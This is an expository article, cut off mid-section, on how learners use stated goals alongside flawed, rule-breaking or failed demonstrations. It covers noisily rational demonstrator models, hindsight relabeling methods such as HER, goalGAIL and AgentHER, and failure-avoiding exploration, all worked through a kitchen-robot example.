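# Learning from a stated goal and flawed demonstrations: failed, risky and contradictory examples, and which signal to trust

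## What does it mean to give a learner a goal and flawed demonstrations?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. One early success was ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon project in which a small neural network learned to drive a vehicle from camera images. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count it among the field's best-known results.

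The person who supplies the recordings, or demonstrations, often also states the goal of the task, either as code that checks the result or as a sentence in plain language. Some robots now take their goals in ordinary words, and a language model gets both signals when a prompt contains an instruction and a few worked examples. The goal and the demonstrations can conflict, because demonstrators make mistakes, cut corners and differ among themselves. How can a learner use such data, and which signal should it trust when a demonstration contradicts the stated goal or a stated rule?

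### Why people supply both

A goal specifies what counts as done but not how to do it. This is convenient for the person who writes the goal, but the learner has to discover the means. The standard method is reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that were rewarded. If the only reward comes at the very end, the learner gets almost nothing from its early trials because nearly all of them fail, and on a physical robot the trials themselves can do damage. A goal can also admit solutions that nobody wanted. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot can satisfy by never moving. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with hand-written reward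 functions, which an optimiser may exploit in ways their designer did not intend.

Demonstrations show the learner how to reach the goal. Osa and colleagues name knot-tying and driving as tasks that are much easier to show than to score. Most people who can tie a knot could not write down a formula that scores knot-tying. Osa and colleagues also argue that demonstrations help when a clear score does exist, as in the game of Go, because they spare the learner a great deal of exploration. Theoretical work from 2017 that they cite finds that demonstrations can reduce the number of trials exponentially. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, started from a policy trained on human play.

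A demonstration does not mark which of its parts matter. A recording captures the necessary movements and the demonstrator's habits and mistakes in the same format. Without a stated goal, a learner with one recording of a success and one of a failure has no grounds for preferring either.

### A cup, a shelf and a laptop

Take a kitchen robot that must put a cup on a shelf. A laptop lies in the way, and it extends 20 cm to each side of the direct line. The stated goal is that the cup ends up on the shelf. The stated rule is that the cup must never pass over the laptop. People have recorded ten demonstrations:

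| Number | What happens | Cup on the shelf? | Cup over the laptop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The cup goes round, 30 cm to the left | Yes | No |
| 2 | The cup goes round, 30 cm to the right | Yes | No |
| 3 | The cup goes straight across, and arrives sooner | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The demonstrator leaves the cup on the counter | No | No |

A **state** *s* describes the situation at one moment, here the positions of the cup, the gripper and the laptop. An **action** *a* is what the robot does next, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. A **trajectory** τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T) is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, so each of the ten demonstrations is a recorded trajectory. A **policy** π(a | s) is the learner's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Every method for learning from demonstrations has to produce a policy.

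A **reward function** R(s, a) attaches a number to each state and action, and the learner tries to maximise the total over the whole attempt:

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the less a late reward counts.

The stated goal is much cruder. It is a test g(s_T) that returns 1 if the final state counts as success and 0 if it does not. The test uses only the final state, whereas a stated rule covers what happens along the way. Researchers call such a rule a constraint and usually write it as a second running total, in which each step has a cost c(s, a) and the summed cost may not exceed a limit *d*. For the laptop, the cost is 1 at every moment the cup is above it, and the limit is 0.

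A designer could instead add the rule to the reward as a penalty, but a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty. If crossing the laptop subtracts 2 units of reward and the time saved adds 3, a learner that maximises reward will cross. Under a limit of zero, crossing is ruled out however much time it saves.

### Copying the actions or inferring the aim

Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrator's action in each recorded state as correct and trains the policy to predict it, typically by minimising the sum of −log π(a | s) over all recorded state-action pairs. It uses no reward function or goal. The method is simple and often works, but its errors compound. A small mistake takes the robot to a state slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next prediction is worse. Gammelli and colleagues describe how the policy can drift in this way into situations that no demonstrator visited.

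Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate how this differs from cloning with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but this doesn't help at a junction the demonstrator never reached. A robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan its own route. The reward is usually assumed, at least to start with, to be a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). In the kitchen, the features φ might record whether the cup is on the shelf, whether it is over the laptop and how much time has passed, and the learner must find the weights *w*.

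The demonstrations do not determine the weights. If the demonstrator acts optimally, the right weights must make the demonstrator's policy worth at least as much as any other policy. Many choices of weights meet that condition, including setting them all to zero, which makes every policy worth nothing. Flawed demonstrations add a worse problem. If all ten cup demonstrations were optimal for the same reward function, they would all earn the same total, the highest possible. A cup abandoned on the counter would then have to be worth as much as a cup on the shelf, after allowing for the effort. No sensible reward function for the task has that property, so at least one demonstration must contain a mistake, and the learner needs a model of the demonstrator that allows for mistakes.

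### The noisily rational demonstrator

The common choice is a model in which people pick better options more often, but not always. For a demonstration it reads:

P(τ | R) = exp(β · R(τ)) / Σ exp(β · R(τ′))

The sum runs over every trajectory τ′ that the demonstrator could have produced. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward.

The coefficient β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely, regardless of reward. As β approaches infinity, the probability concentrates on the best trajectory and the demonstrator becomes perfectly rational. In between, one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory exp(β) times as likely, which is about 2.7 times at β = 1 and 20 times at β = 3. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin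 ε of the best and otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A wider margin gives a smaller β. A variant applies the formula to single actions, replacing the trajectory's reward with the Q-value Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s*.

A learner can apply Bayes' rule to the model to infer the reward function from the demonstrations. It starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and raises the probability of those under which the demonstrations were likely. One bad demonstration is then weak evidence and no longer rules out any reward function.

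How much it counts depends on β, which the data alone cannot supply. Suppose that, of the demonstrators who reached the shelf, five went round the laptop and three crossed it. The best fit is exp(β · Δ) = 5/3, where Δ is the extra reward for going round, so β · Δ is about 0.51. The data determine only this product. An extra reward of 0.51 with β = 1 fits exactly as well as an extra reward of 5.1 with β = 0.1, so these people may hardly mind about the laptop, or they may mind a great deal and be careless. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes the same problem when people rate an AI system's outputs. β is not identifiable without a calibration reward, meaning a reward function that the experimenter already has. The common formula leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Overestimating β seems to be worse than underestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling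 Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds overestimation particularly harmful in both theory and experiments, presumably because the learner then takes every slip for a preference.

The list of alternatives matters too. If "going round" is split into left and right, with the same reward for both, the five detours average 2.5 per option, against three for the crossing. The fit then implies that people slightly *prefer* to carry cups above laptops, even though the demonstrations are the same. Jeon and colleagues warn that the options behind a demonstration are implicit, and a learner that gets them wrong may infer a worse reward. Bobu (2020), in *LESS is More*, traces a related weakness to the model's origins in econometrics, where people choose among a few distinct goods. Arm movements form a continuum, and the standard model counts each of many near-identical paths as a separate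 option.

Human error may not look like random noise. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that in the trajectory version of the model, a person's earlier actions do not help to predict the next one once the current state is known. Under this model, someone who has hesitated at every step is no more likely to hesitate again. But real demonstrators have habits, and if three people all take the same short cut across the laptop, that looks more like a habit or a different view about laptops than a slip of the hand. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) accordingly uses two coefficients, one for the choice of plan and another for how well the person carries it out. However, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that the simple model can approximate many known systematic biases, provided the learner estimates β instead of assuming it. It is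 probably safest to treat the formula as a workable default that becomes less trustworthy the worse the demonstrator is.

### Four faults

"Suboptimal" is the usual word for a bad demonstration, and it covers at least four different things.

A demonstration can miss the goal, like the two that leave the cup on the counter. The goal test catches these at once.

A demonstration can reach the goal wastefully, with pauses or detours. The five trips round the laptop are slightly wasteful, since they swing out 30 cm when a little over 20 cm plus half the width of the cup would be enough. Waste is a matter of degree, and recognizing it requires some idea of a better path.

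A demonstration can reach the goal by breaking a rule. The three crossings pass the goal test and are the fastest of the ten demonstrations. Judged only by success and speed, they rank above the careful detours. Only the rule about the laptop reverses that ranking, so a learner without that rule would favor the demonstrations it should trust least.

Finally, two demonstrations can contradict each other even when neither is wrong, as when one goes left and the other goes right and both directions are fine. You have to compare the recordings to find the conflict.

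Experiments suggest that some flaws in demonstrations do more harm than others. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) tests wasteful and failed demonstrations separately. According to the paper, the pauses and detours in wasteful demonstrations can help the final policy generalise because they cover more of the task space. Failed demonstrations did more harm. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, random noise was added to an expert's actions until 30% or 50% of the demonstrations failed, and the existing methods used for comparison degraded significantly. Random noise produces scattered failures, but a person who has misunderstood the task will fail the same way every time, which is probably worse for a learner.

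Suppose a robot clones all ten cup demonstrations perfectly, since *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, reports that most imitation methods aim to match the expert. In 100 runs, the robot leaves the cup on the counter 20 times and carries it over the laptop 30 times. In the other 50 it goes around the laptop, more widely than it needs to, 30 times to the left and 20 to the right, with no apparent reason for the choice of side. Half the runs satisfy both the goal and the rule, and a thousand more demonstrations in the same proportions would not raise that figure. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a performance ceiling, set by the quality of the demonstrations. A policy that has to commit to a single path does worse. If it minimises squared error, it steers for the average of the demonstrated paths.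 For the eight trips that reached the shelf, that average is (3 × 30 − 2 × 30 + 3 × 0) / 8 = 3.75 cm to the left of the direct line, so the cup passes over the laptop every time.

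## Can a demonstration that missed its goal be reused for another goal?

Two of the ten cup demonstrations count as failures because they end with the cup on the counter and the request was to put it on the shelf. Both would have been correct if the request had been "put the cup on the counter". A learner that can pursue more than one goal could therefore train on them with that request as the label and the recorded movements unchanged. Researchers call this hindsight relabeling.

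Hindsight goal relabeling became a standard part of reinforcement learning after Andrychowicz and colleagues published Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) in 2017. They were working with learners that are rewarded only for reaching the goal and so get almost no reward from their early attempts. Every attempt still ends somewhere, and the learner can afterwards treat that place as its intended goal, as Zhang and Stadie (2022) describe in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*.

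### How relabeling works

The policy has to take the goal as an input. The learner trains π(a | s, g) instead of π(a | s), so that one network can move the cup to the shelf or to the counter, depending on *g*. The learner also needs a map *f* from states to goals, where f(s) is the goal that state *s* satisfies. For a robot arm that moves objects to given coordinates, *f* simply returns the object's position.

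The learner then takes a step from a recorded trajectory, picks a state that the same trajectory reached later, replaces the intended goal *g* with g′ = f(later state), and recomputes the reward. HER gives a reward of 0 when the object is within a small distance of the goal and −1 otherwise. If a cup meant for the shelf ends up on the counter, the trajectory earns −1 at every step under the original goal, like any other failure. When the goal is changed to "counter", the final reward becomes 0, and the learner can tell which actions put the cup there.

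Swapping the goal is legitimate because the goal doesn't affect the physics. If the gripper opens above the counter, the cup lands on the counter, whatever the demonstrator intended. But the learner needs an off-policy training method, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. The usual choice is Q-learning, which estimates the Q-value Q(s, a, g) from stored steps, regardless of who took them.

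With the label "cup on the counter", the two demonstrations that missed the shelf teach the robot how to close the gripper on a cup and where to let go. If the demonstrator lifted the cup before giving up, the states along the way add goals such as "cup 10 cm above the counter". But the cup is never on the shelf in either trajectory, so relabeling can't produce an example of reaching it. The robot still has to learn some other way how high to lift, how to get round the laptop and how to release a cup at the edge of a shelf.

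Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021), in *Wish You Were Here*, describe the same gap in long manipulation tasks. If the learner never sees the reward for the real task, HER can make it very good at reaching states close to where it started but leave it unable to finish the task. They instead draw the substitute goals from the states of a few successful demonstrations, rather than from the learner's own attempt, so practice concentrates on states on the way to the real goal. They tested this on four simulated dexterous tasks for one or two robot arms, such as pushing a 3.5 mm jack plug into its socket, and report that it cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of ten on most of them.

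In the kitchen, the goals would then come from the eight trips that reached the shelf. In three of them, the cup passes above the laptop, so "cup above the laptop" would become a goal for the robot to practise. Relabeling doesn't account for rules about the path, so someone would have to remove those states by hand.

### Relabeling the demonstrations that succeeded

A demonstration that ends on the shelf also reaches many other states along the way, and each can serve as a goal for the steps before it. In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) used this to get more training examples from a small set of demonstrations. Their "expert relabeling" takes a step from a demonstration and replaces the goal with any state the demonstrator reached later. They argue that the demonstrator would have acted the same way if that state had been the goal. A demonstration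 of 100 steps contains nearly 5,000 pairs of a step and a later state, so a few demonstrations can supply training examples for many goals.

They combined this with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network, the discriminator *D*, learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. Its output is close to 1 for steps that look like the demonstrator's and close to 0 for steps that look like the learner's. The learner's reward in their algorithm, goalGAIL, is a mixture:

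(1 − δ) · r + δ · log D(a, s, g)

Here *r* is 1 if the step reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The term log D is near zero when the step looks like the demonstrator's and falls steeply when it does not. Ding and colleagues set δ to 0.1. A step that misses the goal then gets a reward of about −0.07 if it looks as much like the demonstrator's as the learner's (D = 0.5), and about −0.23 if it looks little like the demonstrator's (D = 0.1). So the learner gets some guidance long before it first reaches the goal. Reaching the goal adds about 0.9, which far outweighs these penalties. The algorithm also allows δ to shrink during training so that eventually only the goal matters, though this was unnecessary in these experiments.

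Ding and colleagues gave the learner 20 demonstrations in each of four simulated tasks: moving a point through four rooms with narrow openings, pushing a block, picking up a block and placing it, and stacking two blocks. They measured the share of possible goals that the policy could reach. goalGAIL learned considerably faster than HER, although HER eventually reached the same level. GAIL without relabeling started fast and then stalled because it received no signal of whether it had reached the goal. Expert relabeling improved every method they added it to, including plain behaviour cloning.

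Ding and colleagues also added noise to the demonstrator's actions and replaced between 10% and 50% of them, depending on the task, with random ones. With these demonstrations, cloning combined with HER was barely better than HER alone. The discriminator methods tolerated much noisier demonstrators. Ding and colleagues suggest that a discriminator can reward a step in the right direction without requiring the exact action. The noise was random, though, and consistent mistakes would probably be harder to overcome.

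Expert relabeling makes the strong assumption that each demonstration is approximately the fastest way from any state in it to any later state. If a demonstrator wanders, the assumption fails, and relabeling treats the detour as the right way to reach every later state. In the kitchen, the three trips that go straight over the laptop satisfy the assumption best.

### Why it works at all

It isn't obvious that a learner should gain anything from imitating its own accidents. Zhang and Stadie explain it by comparing two probability distributions over triples of state, action and goal. In the relabeled data, a state and action come first and the goal follows from them, since it is whatever state came later:

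ρ(s, a) · p⁺(s⁺ | s, a)

Here ρ(s, a) is how often the recorded behaviour visits a state and takes an action there, and p⁺ is the distribution of the states that follow. When the trained policy acts, the goal comes first:

p(g) · ρ_π(s, a | g)

Training makes the policy's distribution resemble the data's, so that for any goal the policy acts as past behaviour did when it happened to reach that goal. A divergence measures the mismatch and is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the learner matches only the actions and uses the most common divergence, the objective reduces to minimising −log π(a | s, s⁺), which is behaviour cloning on relabeled data. If it must also match the states, the objective can be rewritten as a form of Q-learning.

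Matching alone would reproduce every detour, so Zhang and Stadie add a second objective, to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. HER's reward already includes this objective, because it gives −1 for each step short of the goal and 0 on arrival, which makes the Q-value roughly minus the number of steps left. They give this as the reason rewards of −1 and 0 work much better in practice than the seemingly equivalent rewards of 0 and 1.

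Their derivation also shows that HER imitates a recorded action as a way to reach the very next state, by raising the action's Q-value for that goal. The action is optimal for that goal, since no action can get there in fewer than one step, but it may have been part of a mistake for reaching a state fifty steps later. Their experiments fit this reading. Q-learning on relabeled data outperformed behaviour cloning on the same data, and adding a cloning term to Q-learning made it worse. Cloning helped only when they restricted it to actions that brought the learner closer to the goal according to its own Q-values.

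### When the outcome was luck

"Fewest steps" leaves out how reliably an action works. Suppose the robot can also throw the cup. A throw reaches the shelf 30% of the time, and careful placing reaches it 90% of the time. The recordings contain 90 throws and 10 placings, all aimed at the shelf. Of these, 27 throws and 9 placings reach it, so 36 attempts are labeled "shelf". A learner that clones these 36 attempts will throw 27/36 = 75% of the time and succeed 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 45% of the time.

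This success rate is higher than the demonstrators' 36%, but half that of placing the cup every time. The 63 throws that missed now carry other labels, such as "cup on the floor", so they no longer count as evidence about the shelf. Ten thousand more attempts in the same mixture would not change the 75%.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, work out what such a learner converges to. If b(a | s) is how often the recordings take action *a* in state *s*, cloning on relabeled data gives

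π(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) · b(a | s)

where Q is, in this case, the chance that the action leads to the goal. For throwing the product is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and for placing it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which gives the three-to-one preference for throwing. A learner that maximised reward would look at Q alone. The cloned policy also multiplies by habit, so a common action with poor odds can beat a rare one with good odds.

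Multiplying by Q still improves the policy, and the robot can repeat the step. If it uses the new policy to make fresh attempts at the shelf, relabels them and clones again, it throws 50% of the time and succeeds 60% of the time. Two more rounds raise its success rate to 75% and then 84%. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this loop converges to the best policy if the updates are exact and the robot commands only the one goal while it collects data.

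With several goals, the loop can make the policy worse. Suppose that when asked to put a cup on the shelf, the robot places it 80% of the time and throws it 20%, for an overall success rate of 78%. Nine requests in ten, however, are to toss a cup into a padded box below the shelf, where missed throws land, and for those it always throws. Relabeling pools all the attempts, and 92% of them are throws. Placing reaches the shelf 90% of the time and throwing 30%, so placing has a weight of 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 and throwing has 0.92 × 0.3 = 0.276. When asked for the shelf, the retrained policy places the cup only 21% of the time, and its success rate drops from 78% to 42%.

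Eysenbach and colleagues call this the averaging step. They built a one-state problem in which it lowered the policies' reward by 13%, and proved that in some problems each further round makes the policy worse. In a small navigation task where they commanded one goal nine times as often as the other, relabeled cloning never learned a good route to the rare goal.

To undo the averaging, they train a second policy π_N(a | s) on the pooled data without telling it the goal, and divide by it:

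π_new(a | s, g) ∝ [π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)] · b(a | s, g)

Here b(a | s, g) is the probability that the robot took action *a* in state *s* when someone had actually asked for goal *g*. The ratio in brackets recovers the Q-values up to a constant, so placing gets three times the weight of throwing. With this correction, the robot, which had an 80:20 habit at the shelf, would place 92% of the time and succeed 85% of the time. On an existing set of goal-reaching benchmarks, the median gain from the correction was only 3%. It was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the goals. They suspect that the standard benchmarks happen to be easy because their data are close to uniform, unlike most human demonstrations.

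The correction doesn't help with the 100 attempts at the start of this example, because all of them aimed at the shelf. The pooled habit and the shelf habit are identical, so they cancel and the learner is back at 45%, which it needs new attempts to improve.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) traces the problem to the label itself. It studies systems such as Decision Transformer, which learns to predict the action that goes with a desired total reward. In its simplest example, a gambling game with three actions, one action always gives a reward of 1, and another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. Of the recordings that earned 1, a third took the bad gamble and won. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and it averages −0.17 because it can't control whether the gamble wins.

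They prove a general condition for the case of unlimited data. A policy trained this way can reach an outcome *z* reliably if, and only if, knowing that a trajectory ended in *z* reveals nothing extra about how the environment behaved:

p(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}) = p(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}, z)

The label "shelf" fails this test because a thrown cup lands on the shelf with probability 0.3, but it always lands there in the trajectories with that label.

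ESPER groups trajectories into clusters and labels each trajectory with its cluster's average result instead of its own. One neural network assigns the clusters while another tries to predict the next state with the help of the cluster label, and the training penalises any clustering that makes the prediction easier. The clusters therefore come to reflect what the agent did rather than how lucky it was. ESPER then trains the policy on the averaged labels. In the kitchen, all 90 throws would carry the label "reaches the shelf 30% of the time" and all 10 placings "90% of the time". A robot asked for 90% would place the cup, and it could learn to do so from the recordings alone.

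In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum score is 1, ESPER scored 0.81, a model conditioned on the raw outcome scored 0.57, and Conservative Q-Learning, a strong method that estimates Q-values, scored 0.70. Training the raw-outcome model on twenty times as much data did not improve its score. ESPER also did better in Connect Four, but the size of the gap is unclear because Paster and colleagues give conflicting figures for the raw-outcome model there, 0.8 in one place and at most 0.2 in another. ESPER needs a decent model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. Paster and colleagues tested ESPER only with total reward as the goal, and concede that an average may make less sense for other goals, such as a picture of the desired scene.

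For a fixed set of recordings, Paster and colleagues' diagnosis seems more useful, because it applies even when every demonstrator had the same goal. If the robot can try again, repeated relabeling is simpler and also works, provided the robot keeps trying for the goal that matters.

Keeping the failures under their original goal also helps, but only partly. Suppose the learner stores every attempt twice, once with the goal "shelf" and once with whatever it achieved. Successful throws are therefore stored twice under "shelf", giving 117 throws with that goal, of which 54 arrived. The learner estimates a 46% chance for a throw whose true chance is 30%. It estimates 95% for placing, so it still ranks placing above throwing. But if the alternative were a slow, certain method worth 0.4 after discounting, the inflated estimate would lead the learner to throw.

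### Goals in words

When the goal is a position for a cup, software can compute which goal a state satisfies. When the goal is a sentence, such as a request to find a supplier below a certain price, no formula can identify what a failed attempt achieved, so somebody has to write the new goal. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026), a single-author preprint from March, uses language models to write it. The learners are agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by operating websites or calling software tools. In Ding's example, an agent compares seven suppliers correctly but settles on one just above the price cap, so its work could still serve as a good demonstration for a different request.

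AgentHER processes each failed run in four stages. First, a detector classifies the failure and discards runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations. An extractor then lists what the run did achieve, using only facts in its record. In the third stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes a new request that the run would satisfy and scores its confidence in the match. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scores the match independently, and the pair of run and request normally enters the training data only if both scores pass a threshold. If no relabeling attempt passes both checks, a fallback rule can accept a pair on GPT-4o-mini's score alone, as long as that score reaches 80% of the threshold. The last stage turns the accepted pairs into training examples.

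For the main test Ding used WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on realistic copies of websites, with 612 tasks for collecting data and 200 held back for the evaluation. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, supplied 3,000 failed runs and 500 successful ones, and AgentHER accepted 2,144 of the failures. Ding then trained several models on different versions of the data. These are the success rates on the held-back tasks for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5:

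| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the model as released) | 8.2% |
| The 3,000 failures with their original requests | 13.9% |
| The same failures, each marked as a failed attempt | 14.5% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

The gains over training on successes alone were between 7.6 and 8.7 percentage points on WebArena across four models, and between 7.6 and 11.4 points on ToolBench, a benchmark of calls to online services. Marking the failures added less than a point to leaving them unmarked, so on this evidence a bare marker recovers very little of what a failed run contains. (Other ways to learn from marked failures do better, and the next section takes them up.)

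One of Ding's ablations paired the failures with random requests instead of fitting ones. The success rate was 20.4%, still above the 17.8% for successes alone. So about 2.6 of the 8.7 points may come from the larger volume of data, or from another part of the training recipe, and the remaining six from getting the new goal right. Removing the confidence threshold raised the share of bad labels to 15% and lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

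To check the labels, three annotators with doctoral training in the field judged samples of the accepted pairs without seeing the scores. They found 97.1% valid on WebArena and 96.0% on ToolBench. With a single judge, the WebArena figure was 94.1%. Ding presents this as halving the error rate, but the samples are small (four bad pairs out of 137 against ten out of 169), so the difference is only suggestive.

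The models that Ding trained are all from 2024 or earlier, and the best one solved 37.7% of the held-back tasks. It is unclear how much a stronger agent would gain. When Ding repeated the cycle, using failures from the newly trained model, the success rate rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%, but the share of failures that AgentHER could relabel shrank each time. Better agents seem to fail in ways that are harder to reinterpret. Language models produced all the new goals, and Ding did not compare them with goals written by people. The annotators would catch a request that doesn't fit its run, but Ding didn't ask them whether anyone should make that request.

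About 31% of the WebArena failures were runs that violated a condition stated in the request, and these were among the runs that gained most from relabeling. The new request leaves the condition out, which is harmless for a price cap. In the cups example, though, the same procedure would relabel a run that carried a cup over the laptop as a perfect demonstration of "get the cup to the shelf by the shortest way". The relabeling model has instructions to make the request natural, truthful and about as complex as the original, but none of those instructions would prevent this mislabeling.

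Luck can affect AgentHER too, because it trains on runs selected by how they turned out. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by testing the new label. Its system also asks a language model for a task description that would make the failed behaviour correct, but it then runs the agent again on the rewritten task. About half of the original failures turn into passes. Suppose the robot repeats each of its 36 successful attempts at the shelf and keeps only those that succeed again. About eight throws and eight placings remain, and a learner that clones them succeeds 60% of the time instead of 45%. Each label requires another run, which takes little effort on a simulated website but much more on a robot.

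Unlike AgentHER, BREW leaves the model's weights unchanged and turns the runs into a library of written recipes that the agent can look up, such as how to export a document to PDF. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 53.3% to 61.7% with one planning model and from 63.0% to 68.3% with a newer one. These gains come from the whole system, and the main comparisons do not isolate the effect of relabeling.

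ECHO, a 2025 method by Hu and colleagues, rewrites the steps as well as the goal. As Ding describes it, the agent does this while it works, in a scratchpad that it consults on later tasks. Ding adapted ECHO to produce training data instead, and this version reached 21.6% with the small Qwen model, against 26.5% for AgentHER. Ding's explanation is that rewriting the steps can amplify errors in reasoning. That is plausible, since nobody has executed the rewritten steps, but the comparison used Ding's adaptation and may understate how well the original ECHO works.

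### Relabeling without a map from states to goals

HER assumes that a goal is either achieved or not and that each state satisfies exactly one goal, given by the map *f*. Everyday goals don't fit these assumptions. Many different kitchens count as "the dishes are washed", and a cup on the shelf satisfies "cup on the shelf", "counter clear" and "cup out of the child's reach" all at once. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, drop both assumptions. Their method, LEO, updates its estimates for every goal on a list after every step instead of choosing one. Kaelbling proposed this in 1993 for small problems, but relabeling each step hundreds of times is too slow for large ones. LEO avoids the repeated relabeling with a network that takes only the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each pair of goal and action, so a single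 pass updates them all.

Matthews and colleagues tested LEO on a version of Craftax, a survival game with freshly generated worlds, using 512 goals such as "stand next to a tree" or "craft a diamond pickaxe". Learning about all 512 goals with LEO took 34% longer than learning about one, while naive relabeling was 264 times slower than LEO. LEO beat methods that take the goal as an input, mostly because it did better on hard goals. It did worse on some easy goals, apparently because a network that isn't given the goal has to spread its capacity over all of them. Training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it, with LEO as the teacher, fixed this.

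An all-goals update should also remove the luck bias from the throwing example, although Matthews and colleagues do not present it that way. A throw that misses the shelf counts as both a success for "cup on the floor" and a failure for "cup on the shelf". Every throw is therefore counted, and the estimates for the shelf come out at 30% and 90%. However, someone must list the goals in advance and supply a reward test for each. That is feasible for a kitchen robot with a few dozen jobs. An assistant that takes any request in plain language has no such list, and its tests would have to come from something like AgentHER's judges, which have errors of 3 or 4%.

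## What can a failed attempt teach when it is marked as a failure?

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether 18-month-old children copy what an adult does or what the adult is trying to do. In one task, the adult tried three times to pull apart a toy dumbbell, but each time a hand slipped off the end. Across five such tasks, ten children who saw only failed attempts performed the intended act in 80% of trials. Ten others who saw the adult succeed did so in 76%, and two control groups that saw no attempt at the act did so in 20% and 24%. In a second experiment, 60% of children who watched a person fail to pull the dumbbell apart then did it themselves, compared with only 10% of those who watched mechanical pincers slip off it in the same way.

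The movement alone evidently wasn't enough. The children seem to have assumed that the person was trying to do something and worked out what it was. On that assumption, a failed attempt shows a motion that doesn't work and roughly where to look for one that does. A learner can use this evidence only if it keeps the original goal and knows that the attempt missed it. Hindsight relabeling instead replaces the goal.

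The two kitchen demonstrators who left the cup on the counter weren't trying to reach the shelf, so their recordings are little help in deciding where to search. Now suppose two people try to reach it. One lifts the cup 32 cm and the other 36 cm, and both times it hits the edge of the shelf, because it needs to rise at least 39 cm.

### Searching near the failures without repeating them

An ordinary learner would fit a bell curve to the two heights and choose the peak, 34 cm. That makes sense when demonstrations scatter around a success, but here the cup hits the shelf again. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, proposed methods that deliberately avoid repeating the demonstrator's mistakes. Their main tool is a distribution with a hole in the middle, which they make by subtracting a narrow bell curve from a wide one with the same centre:

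D(x) = 2 · N(x; μ, wide) − N(x; μ, narrow)

The factor of 2 keeps the total probability at one. With the right widths, the probability is zero at μ, the average of the failures, and highest some distance away on either side. In one setting that Grollman and Billard illustrate, the peaks are three standard deviations from μ. The failed heights, 32 and 36 cm, have a mean of 34 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm, so the robot would next try 28 cm or 40 cm. At 40 cm the cup clears the shelf. If the robot tries 28 cm, it adds that failure to the data, refits the curve and tries again.

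A parameter ε between 0 and 1 sets the depth of the hole. At 0 the donut is close to an ordinary bell curve, and the robot copies the average. The setting comes from the demonstrations themselves:

ε = 1 − 1 / (1 + V)

V is the variance among the attempts at that point in the motion, so the robot copies the attempts where they agree and explores where they differ. One weakness is that ε depends on the unit of measurement. A spread of 0.1 metres per second gives an ε of 0.01, but the same spread written as 10 centimetres per second gives 0.99, so someone has to choose a sensible scale.

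*Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), Grollman and Billard's extended account, describes two tasks for a single joint of a robot arm. In one, the arm has to knock a foam block upright from below without toppling it. In the other, it has to launch a ball into a basket with a catapult. Each run began with two failed attempts, recorded while a person guided the arm by hand. The robot received no score and kept trying until it succeeded, which took 4.2 trials on average for the block and 6.7 for the basket.

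Grollman and Billard also ran a version with a graded score and compared it with PoWER, a method that averages past attempts, weighted by score, and adds random noise. The donut method needed 4.3 trials for the block and 7.7 for the basket, against 4.6 and 11.0 for PoWER. The larger difference was in consistency, with a standard deviation on the basket of 0.6 trials for the donut method and 5.3 for PoWER. The basket figures come from only three sets of demonstrations. The donut method had done about as well without the score.

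With more than one joint, neighbouring donuts can fill in each other's holes. Grollman and Billard therefore switched to one broad bell curve with a hole at every failed attempt:

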